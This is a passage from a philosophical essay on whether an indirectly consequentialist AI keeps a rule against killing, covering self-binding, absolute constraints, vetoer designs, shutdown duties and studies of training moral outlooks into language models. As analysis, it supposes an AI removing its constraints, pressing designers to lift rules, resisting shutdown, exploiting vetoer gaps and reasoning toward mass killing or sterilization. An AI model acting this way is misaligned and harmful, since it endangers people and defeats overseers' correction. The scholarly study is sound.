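In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton looks for the problem in the wrong place. They think a consequentialist's friendships are threatened by the conditions that govern his commitment to them, not just by his motives. The hospital's patients have a similar problem, because even if the AI's devotion to them is entirely sincere, they also need to know what would make the AI give it up.

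Higher stakes make the rule last longer but may not prevent it from lapsing. If the AI's false-alarm rate halves every year, it falls from 10% to the break-even rate of 3.6% in about a year and a half. If each mistake kills 1,000 people instead of one and the gains stay the same, reaching the new, lower break-even rate takes about eleven and a half years, only ten years longer. An AI whose improvement levelled off before then would keep the rule, but whether improvement will level off is a question about technology, and the moral theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

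The AI might also drop the rule too early. Suppose it reviews its reliability every month and has a 5% chance each time of wrongly concluding that it no longer needs the rule. If the errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of making this mistake at least once in a year. An AI that understood this would review the rule less often or demand better evidence before dropping it. Either change would make the mistake less likely, but neither would give the AI a reason to keep the rule once it really was reliable enough.

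The AI's unreliability gave it a good reason to adopt the rule, but that reason lasts only as long as the unreliability does. The AI might argue that it is still rational to follow the rule because it was rational to adopt it. The philosopher David Gauthier once made a similar assumption about self-interest, holding that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. Parfit (2001) objects that a disposition can be in our interests even when it would be irrational to act on it, and that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. Both points seem to apply to doing good as well.

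Reasons based on other people's trust may last longer, because patients don't automatically learn that the AI has improved. A rule that rests on both kinds of reason can therefore survive the loss of one if the other is strong enough.

### Binding oneself in advance

An AI that foresaw this might try to make itself unable to drop the rule. Parfit discusses a case, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work, in which it is rational to give up control over one's later choices.

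A robber breaks into Parfit's house and threatens to start shooting his children in five minutes unless he opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If Parfit hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. If Parfit refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. Parfit has a drug that makes people temporarily very irrational. He takes it and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone, since a man in this state is unlikely to write down his license plate number.

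Taking the drug is rational even though it makes Parfit act irrationally. He calls this "rational irrationality". In the same way, a consequentialist AI could have good reason to make itself follow a rule even in cases where breaking the rule would later be right.

Binding itself to a rule could be valuable for an AI when people respond to what it is disposed to do. Suppose patients check an AI's policy before they come to the hospital. Once they have come, an AI that counts only what its acts will cause has a reason to betray them. If it binds itself beforehand, in a way that patients can check, it can earn their trust and make sure that it deserves that trust.

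Conflict can provide another reason. Williams points out that a utilitarian will always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, leading the utilitarian to do something more drastic, and so on. The result may be disastrous even though the utilitarian could justify each step. Williams thinks that, to limit such conflicts, people need a deep disposition against pre-emptive action. An AI that expected to face such opponents could have reason to give itself that disposition.

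An agent that only expects to become more reliable has much less reason to bind itself. Suppose an AI will face 1,000 cases a year for ten years, with a false-alarm rate of 10% for the first two years and 1% after that. If it follows the rule for two years and then calculates, it saves about 209 more lives than if it follows the rule for all ten. It would therefore do better to bind itself only for two years, or until it had passed some test, but the binding would give patients no protection after that.

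The AI might still choose a permanent rule if it feared that something would go wrong with its later self, such as someone tampering with its goals. If tampering would lead to 10,000 deaths that a permanent rule would prevent, the rule would be worth having as long as the chance of tampering was above about 2%. The AI would also have to believe that its present judgment about the rule was better than its future judgment, and an agent that is steadily improving will often believe the opposite.

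Binding oneself can also go badly. In another of Parfit's examples, he is on a desert island with a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for himself. The man uses threats to enslave Parfit, who escapes by becoming someone who ignores all threats and making sure the man can tell. This works until the man forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit ignores him, and they both die. Ignoring this threat wasn't rational, although it was rational for Parfit to become someone who ignores threats.

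The man with the bomb has bound himself too, and that gives him his power. An AI might similarly calculate that it would do more good if people knew it would carry out terrible threats whenever they tried to stop it. So an AI's ability to bind itself helps people only if it binds itself to the right things.

An AI would also need a commitment it couldn't undo. Parfit's drug keeps working even if he changes his mind, but an AI that merely resolved never to reconsider a rule could later reconsider that resolution. The more capable the AI became, the harder it would be to find a constraint it couldn't remove.

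### Forgetting the theory

The AI could go further and make itself stop believing in consequentialism. Humans may not need to do this, because they can be strongly disposed not to kill even while thinking that killing would sometimes be right. But an AI that always did what it thought was right could keep the rule after the rule stopped being useful only if it believed that breaking the rule was wrong.

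Someone would have to install that belief. Parfit imagines learning that he is fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. He couldn't keep the belief if he remembered how he got it, so the hypnotist would have to make him forget the hypnosis too. An AI could have another copy of itself install the belief. But that copy would still believe in consequentialism, and it could reverse the change whenever it decided the time was right.

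The AI could instead ask its developers to replace its theory with a false belief. They would need to know which false belief would have the best results, and they would presumably rely on the AI's advice. But the AI wants to forget its theory because it doesn't trust its own judgment about when to break rules, and choosing a moral belief it could never reconsider seems harder than judging when to break a rule. If the developers ignored its advice and chose a belief themselves, the new belief might protect people very well, but the theory would no longer explain the protection.

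False moral beliefs can also do serious harm. Suppose the AI comes to believe that causing a death is always wrong. It is running a vaccination program in which a million doses will save 1,000 people and kill one through side effects. It cancels the program, and 999 more people die than if it had continued.

The developers could choose a narrower belief, such as that it is wrong to kill one patient to benefit others. The AI might then ask why this is wrong when vaccinating people is permissible. There may be a good answer, but if consequentialism is true, no answer can correctly explain why killing the patient is wrong even when it does the most good. People can hold conflicting beliefs for decades without noticing. A very capable reasoner would be more likely to notice and might resolve the conflict by giving up the belief its developers installed. The developers could try to prevent this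 by making the AI worse at spotting contradictions, but it would then make more mistakes in its other work.

The AI might also rediscover consequentialism. Railton imagines consequentialists erasing their theory from human memory to appease a demon, and adds that they might have to prevent its resurgence. That would be difficult, because the theory takes one sentence to state and many books discuss it. Even an AI that had never read those books could ask why hospitals have their rules, and it would find that many of the reasons concern results. If 10,000 copies each had an independent 0.1% chance of working out the theory in a given year, at least one almost certainly would, and it could tell the others.

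Parfit proposed keeping evidence of how people's beliefs had changed, as a safeguard in case the replacement morality proved disastrous. That evidence would make the old beliefs even easier to rediscover, because an AI that found it would learn what it used to believe and why it had wanted to forget.

If the AI's reasons for forgetting the theory still applied, it should forget it again. But an AI that could see through its installed beliefs would probably reason better than the one that had asked for them. If it had wanted to forget the theory because it made too many mistakes, it might find that it no longer made so many.

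## What designers should build if the theory is right

In Hare's story, an archangel brings up ordinary children and gives them firm principles because he knows they will reason badly. The people who build a very capable AI may instead be like ordinary parents who can't easily tell whether their child is an archangel.

If a form of consequentialism is correct, it has implications for the AI's designers as well as for the AI. The designers are human, so Hooker's reasons for people to follow rules apply to their choice of what to build.

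### The argument for fallible designers

Designers who accept act-consequentialism should build whichever AI they expect to do the most good. In the false-alarm model, an AI whose mistakes would each kill 1,000 people should follow the rule against killing if the chance that its false-alarm rate is 10% is at least about one in 2,750. The same threshold applies to designers who decide on its behalf. If they think there is a 1% chance that the rate is 10%, they should expect to lose about 950 lives over 1,000 cases by letting the AI calculate, so they should give it the rule.

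The designers can be right about this even if the AI is an archangel and knows it, because they have to choose on the evidence they have. They may also overrate their AI because they have spent years on it or expect to make money from it, which is the kind of bias Moore warned about.

Barrington (2023) makes a related argument in *Absolutist AI*. If people learn that an AI wants to do something terrible, either they should want it to do this or something has gone wrong with the AI. Suppose they initially put the chance that they should want it to kill millions of innocent people at one in a million, and the chance that training has mistakenly made it want to do so at one in a thousand. If they then discover that it does want to kill millions, it is about 1,000 times more likely that the AI has gone wrong than that they should want it to go ahead, so a rule that stops it will almost always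 stop a mistake.

A utilitarian designer could object that the rare exception might do more good than all the mistakes do harm. Suppose the same odds apply to converting everyone into hedonium, and that a mistaken conversion would produce nothing of value. If a universe of hedonium would be more than about 1,000 times as valuable as humanity's future, the designer should expect the rule to do more harm than good.

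But designers could choose a rule that can be revised. They could build an AI that lets people change it, keep the rule while they investigate, and lift the rule if they become convinced that the AI is right. If the future will last a billion years, a delay of a century loses about one ten-millionth of it. An investigation with a one in a million chance of preventing a mistake that would ruin the whole future would be worth ten times what the delay loses.

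This is a good argument for a rule that people can lift. Such a rule protects people from the AI's mistakes, but if utilitarian designers became convinced that hedonium was best, their theory would imply that they should lift the rule.

### Why the AI need not agree

None of this gives the AI a reason to keep the rule. An archangel could accept that its designers were right to install the rule, given what they knew, and still conclude that it would do more good by breaking it. If it acted on the theory, it would also have a reason to remove the rule, or to use whatever means worked best to persuade the designers to remove it.

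The argument about designers suggests that people who accept the correct theory should avoid building an AI that acts on it directly, whereas the indirect argument was supposed to show that an AI acting on the theory would protect people. A few people would still believe in consequentialism while the AI decided in some other way, which resembles Parfit's idea of a partly self-effacing theory.

Human parents have help that AI designers may lack. D'Alessandro suspects that ordinary people who became convinced that their favorite moral theory condoned risking human extinction would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. Common sense, uncertainty, aversion to risk and social pressure also keep people from acting on principles with disastrous implications. He thinks we can't rely on the same things to restrain an AI.

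So designers need a safeguard that works even when the AI understands why they want it and disagrees.

### Rules with a calculator behind them

One design, Bauer's artificial moral agent, copies Hare's two levels by combining established moral rules with a utility calculator. The rules have priority, and the calculator settles conflicts between them. In another version, the machine calculates whenever it has time and falls back on rules when it doesn't. A fast enough AI would nearly always have time, so it would rarely use the rules.

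Putting the rules first is better for the sixth patient, as long as the designers word them so that his case doesn't count as a conflict. But they would have to check every pair of rules for similar problems, and fifty rules make 1,225 pairs. If they overlook a possible conflict in 1% of the pairs, about twelve conflicts could still lead the AI from the rules to the calculator.

Hooker thinks that people would lose confidence in a system of rules if act-utilitarian calculation settled conflicts between the rules. One could reply that a calculator might increase people's confidence by giving every conflict a definite answer. That may reassure five patients who need organs, but a sixth person whose organs could save them would want to know whether the answer was to sacrifice him.

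*Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares this design with a rival that tries to give a machine virtues. It argues that both raise problems because human cognition and moral reasoning are related in complicated ways, with particular attention to the analogies researchers draw when trying to replicate human morality in machines.

It is reasonable to worry about borrowing from Hare, because he relies on people's repugnance at breaking their principles, and a program can store the same principles without feeling it. The machine might still be as reliable as a person, since a rule it can't rewrite might be firmer than a feeling. But designers would need evidence about the machine, because Hare's evidence comes from people.

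### Acts that an AI refuses at any price

Barrington proposes that designers train an AI to refuse certain acts, no matter how much good those acts would do. An AI with such absolute constraints pursues its goals like any other agent, except that it will not use certain means.

He applies this to an AI that would otherwise replace humans with super-beneficiaries. Designers could try to prevent this by making the AI believe something false, for example that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. But a capable learner might realize the belief is false, and if the designers made the AI unable to give it up, the AI would draw further conclusions from it. It might decide that humans are so valuable because of their DNA, and then replace them with a vast number of creatures that have human DNA but no feelings.

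Designers can give an AI an absolute constraint against killing people without giving it any false beliefs. The AI can believe that replacing people with super-beneficiaries would be better, which is correct if total utilitarianism is true, and still refuse to kill anyone to make room for them. This is a large advantage over making the AI forget its moral theory, which would leave it with a false belief that it might later discover.

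Risk is hard to handle. An AI that refused any act with some chance of killing someone could do nothing, and one that refused only acts that were certain to kill would take terrible risks. Barrington suggests a compromise based on an act's "deontic weight", which measures how far it upholds or violates the agent's duties. The AI multiplies the weight of each possible violation by its probability, adds up the results and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some number. It chooses the act with the best rounded total and uses expected value to break ties.

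The table assumes that killing one person has a weight of −1, that the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1, and that it has an alternative that would kill nobody.

| Act | Expected deontic weight | After rounding | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a 1% risk of killing one person | −0.01 | 0 | Takes the risk if this does enough good |
| Taking a 1% risk of killing 1,000 people | −10 | −10 | Refuses |
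| Letting the sixth patient die, if this counts as killing | −1 | −1 | Refuses |
| Running a vaccination program that will save 1,000 people and kill one | −1 | −1 | Refuses, if side effects count |

Barrington prefers this to ignoring small probabilities, which would treat a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion as equally acceptable.

The last row shows how much depends on the wording of the duty. The AI might try to justify the vaccination program by considering one dose at a time, since a one in a million risk of death rounds to zero. But Barrington wants the rounding to include risks the agent has already taken, because otherwise an agent could carry out a forbidden killing by dividing it into many small risks. To permit the program, designers would therefore have to say that side effects don't count, or count for less. An AI that wanted to kill people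 would then have a reason to look for plans that killed them as a side effect.

### The price of a constraint

An agent with absolute constraints can also behave strangely when it is uncertain. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, and not pulling it will leave many other people to die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger.

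A 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough lives may depend on it. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull the trigger, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. He should therefore do something he would refuse to do if he knew whether the chamber was loaded.

This violates the sure-thing principle, a standard principle of decision theory. Critics argue that agents who violate such principles will sometimes do worse than they could have. Barrington replies that an agent with duties doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so a worse outcome doesn't show that it has failed by its own standards.

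That defends the AI's rationality, but consequentialist designers do judge by outcomes, so they have to count these losses against the constraint. Ronnie also has a reason not to check the chamber. If he looked, he would never pull the trigger, and anyone who needed him to pull it would die. A hospital AI with a similar constraint could have a reason to avoid a blood test, because the result might rule out a treatment it thinks is worth the risk. Designers who want an AI to check its facts would need a separate rule requiring it to do so.

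### Training and enforcing the constraint

Barrington describes two ways to build such an AI. The more direct way is to punish it during training for taking unacceptable risks, even when the outcome is good. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of curing a headache and a 50% chance of killing the patient, designers should punish the AI for prescribing it, even if the patient lives.

The other way is to train two systems, one that looks for plans that maximize reward and one that vetoes any plan with too high a risk of violating a duty. The maximizer can carry out only the plans that the vetoer allows. Unlike the reviewing system in a two-level AI, the vetoer doesn't consider whether a rule is still useful, so evidence that the AI has become more reliable gives it no reason to apply the rules less strictly.

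But the vetoer will make mistakes too. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent. If the maximizer proposes 100 harmful plans, there is a 63% chance that the vetoer approves at least one. Barrington expects the maximizer to learn to assign no value to plans that the vetoer would reject, but it could also learn which harmful plans the vetoer tends to approve. He acknowledges elsewhere that an AI would have a motive to find loopholes in its duties. If its only duty were not to kill, for example, it might make people so miserable that they killed themselves.

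A constraint could also make it safer for an AI to learn after its release. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try acts that may not be best, and some of these would be catastrophic even if tried only once. Barrington would forbid the AI to try the most harmful acts, and he thinks the AI would lose little because those acts are so unlikely to be best.

People can lift the rule only if the AI lets them. Barrington would give the AI duties not to interfere with its shutdown button and to shut down if someone presses it. The AI could prefer to keep running, just as it could believe that super-beneficiaries would be better than humans, but its duties would take priority over both the preference and the belief.

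Some writers argue that such constraints won't last because advanced AIs will learn to maximize expected value, which earns more reward. Barrington replies that maximizing expected value would earn less reward if training punished every violation, however much good it did. This seems right during training, but afterwards an AI able to rewrite itself might remove its constraints unless one of them forbade that too. That constraint would be only as reliable as its wording and the training behind it.

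### Giving the AI a whole deontological theory

Absolute constraints may be useful, but D'Alessandro argues that going further and making the AI a deontologist could be dangerous. One of his examples is an AI that opposes procreation.

Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and someone's life will contain 50 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. That would ordinarily seem to be a good life. But if creating her counts as causing both, the pain weighs 100 and the pleasure only 50, so it is wrong to create her. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to have almost any child.

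An AI with these principles need not stop other people from having children, because deontologists usually hold that each agent is responsible for its own violations. But suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so to help create 10^23 people. It would regard its help as an enormous wrong that it was going to commit. Some deontologists think that an agent may commit a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from committing a larger one later. If the AI agreed, it could justify killing all roughly 10^10 people alive today, since it would avoid helping to create ten trillion people for each one it killed.

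If an AI's principles ruled out killing, it might consider sterilizing everyone by nonlethal means, or persuading a few leaders who could then persuade or coerce the rest. It might also refuse to help or shut itself down. D'Alessandro points out that developers would probably replace an AI that ignored many of their requests, and might respond to unwanted shutdowns by preventing it from destroying itself.

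Very few deontologists would endorse any of this, and one could deny that causing someone to exist means causing all her pain. The example still shows that a protective-sounding rule, such as one against causing harm, can endanger people when a powerful agent follows it consistently.

Designers could put safety rules on top of the deontological theory, but D'Alessandro doubts that this is easy. If the theory includes a duty that only ending procreation would satisfy, and the safety rules forbid the AI from promoting an end to procreation, it is unclear what the AI should do. He also says that a simple limit on acceptable risk gives an AI no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to extinction when it can't avoid both. Barrington's rounding method handles that choice well, because it would give a thousand deaths a weight of −1,000 and extinction a weight of about −8 billion.

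The designs fail in different places.

| Design | The hospital act | Converting everyone into hedonium | What could defeat the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator first, rules when time is short | Does it | Does it | The AI has time to calculate |
| Rules first, calculator for conflicts | Refuses, unless it sees a conflict between rules | Refuses, unless it sees a conflict between rules | An overlooked conflict |
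| Absolute constraints with a goal underneath | Refuses | Refuses | A loophole, or a harmful plan that the vetoer misses |
| Deontology with extra weight on harms | Probably refuses, since the gain is only four lives | Refuses if creating happy beings counts for little | The same extra weight on harms, which could favor extinction |

On these comparisons, consequentialist designers have most reason to give an AI a few constraints against specific catastrophes and a duty to accept correction. They would accept that this makes some outcomes worse, and they would still need to find out whether training had worked.

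### What a small experiment found

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether training can give a language model a particular moral outlook. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to be helpful but gave it no safety training. They then wrote four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. Three came from moral theories, one each from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth, called "subordinate", required the model to take its goals from human beings and serve them.

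For each constitution, a much larger model criticized and rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests until they fitted the principles. The researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In another version of the experiment, all 500 rewritten answers concerned harassment.

They tested each copy on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They also asked each copy whether it would endorse various statements about ethics, including 100 that tested for utilitarian views and 100 for deontological ones. Another AI model judged the answers.

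| Constitution | Harmful answers after varied safety training | Harmful answers after harassment training only | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with deontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | Not applicable | 61% | 63% |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 59% | 69% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 16% | 63% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 82% | 13% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 25% | 30% |

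The agreement figures are for the copies with varied safety training.

All four constitutions made the model much safer, even when its safety examples covered only harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues found no significant difference between the consequentialist and deontological copies after varied training, but the consequentialist copy was the safest after training on harassment alone. After training on illegal acts alone, it gave harmful answers more often than the deontological copy (13.3% versus 10.2%). A designer who compared constitutions on only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong one for a different situation.

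The copies also took on the expected moral views, although no training example included a direct question about them. The result was least clear for the subordinate copy, which agreed with only a third of the statements about deferring to authority. It hedged on most of the rest and openly disagreed with just 5%.

The copy trained on the consequentialist constitution learned from an indirect form of consequentialism, close to the theory in the indirect argument. The constitution distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, and it allows agents to follow rules of thumb and social norms when these reliably lead to better outcomes. When asked whether it had duties that it must always uphold regardless of consequences, the version trained on harassment replied that this depended on the duties, and that upholding them would be right if it led to the best overall outcomes.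 An AI that acted on that answer would keep its rules only while they were useful.

HarmBench can't show whether a model would act on its constitution. One request in the training data was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and all four constitutions led to a refusal, each with its own reasons. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same kind of response to requests like those in HarmBench. The hospital act tests premise 4 because four people die if the model refuses, and refusing a HarmBench request has no consequence of that kind.

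A seven-billion-parameter model is also far too weak for the problem to arise. It can't run a hospital, conceal a killing, or discover why its developers gave it a rule and test a copy of itself without that rule. Experiments on it can show that a few hundred examples change what a model says about ethics and how it responds to other kinds of harm, but not whether a much more capable model would keep those dispositions when it had good evidence against them.

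Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that designers should prefer moral outlooks that a model already represents coherently from its original training, because its behavior is then easier to predict in new situations. They worry that mixing examples from several outlooks could produce "a kind of ethical Frankenstein". Indirect consequentialism could have a similar problem, because an agent following it must judge by results but feel strongly about rules, and a model might generalize from either the judging or the feeling.

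### What models say about their reasons

Designers might hope that reading a model's reasoning would show them which half it had picked up. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of language models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The groups differed in size and in features such as age, gender and social status. The models either reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterwards, and another model classified their reasons.

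Models gave more deontological reasons than consequentialist ones when the researchers asked them to reason before deciding, but their explanations were more often consequentialist when they decided first.

The study found no significant overall relation between a model's score on a general test of knowledge and the kind of reasons it gave. But more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. This seems sensible, since counting lives can't settle a choice between groups of equal size.

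The labels are rough. Samway and colleagues count saving the vulnerable as a deontological reason, though a consequentialist who gives priority to the worse off could offer it too. They count saving the most lives as consequentialist, though many deontologists would also save the larger group if the car had to hit someone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the dilemmas involves killing a person who would otherwise be safe in order to use his organs.

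The difference between reasoning and explanation still matters to designers, because inspectors will often ask an AI to explain what it has already done. If a hospital AI explained a thousand ordinary decisions by their good results, the inspectors couldn't tell from those explanations whether it would treat the sixth patient.
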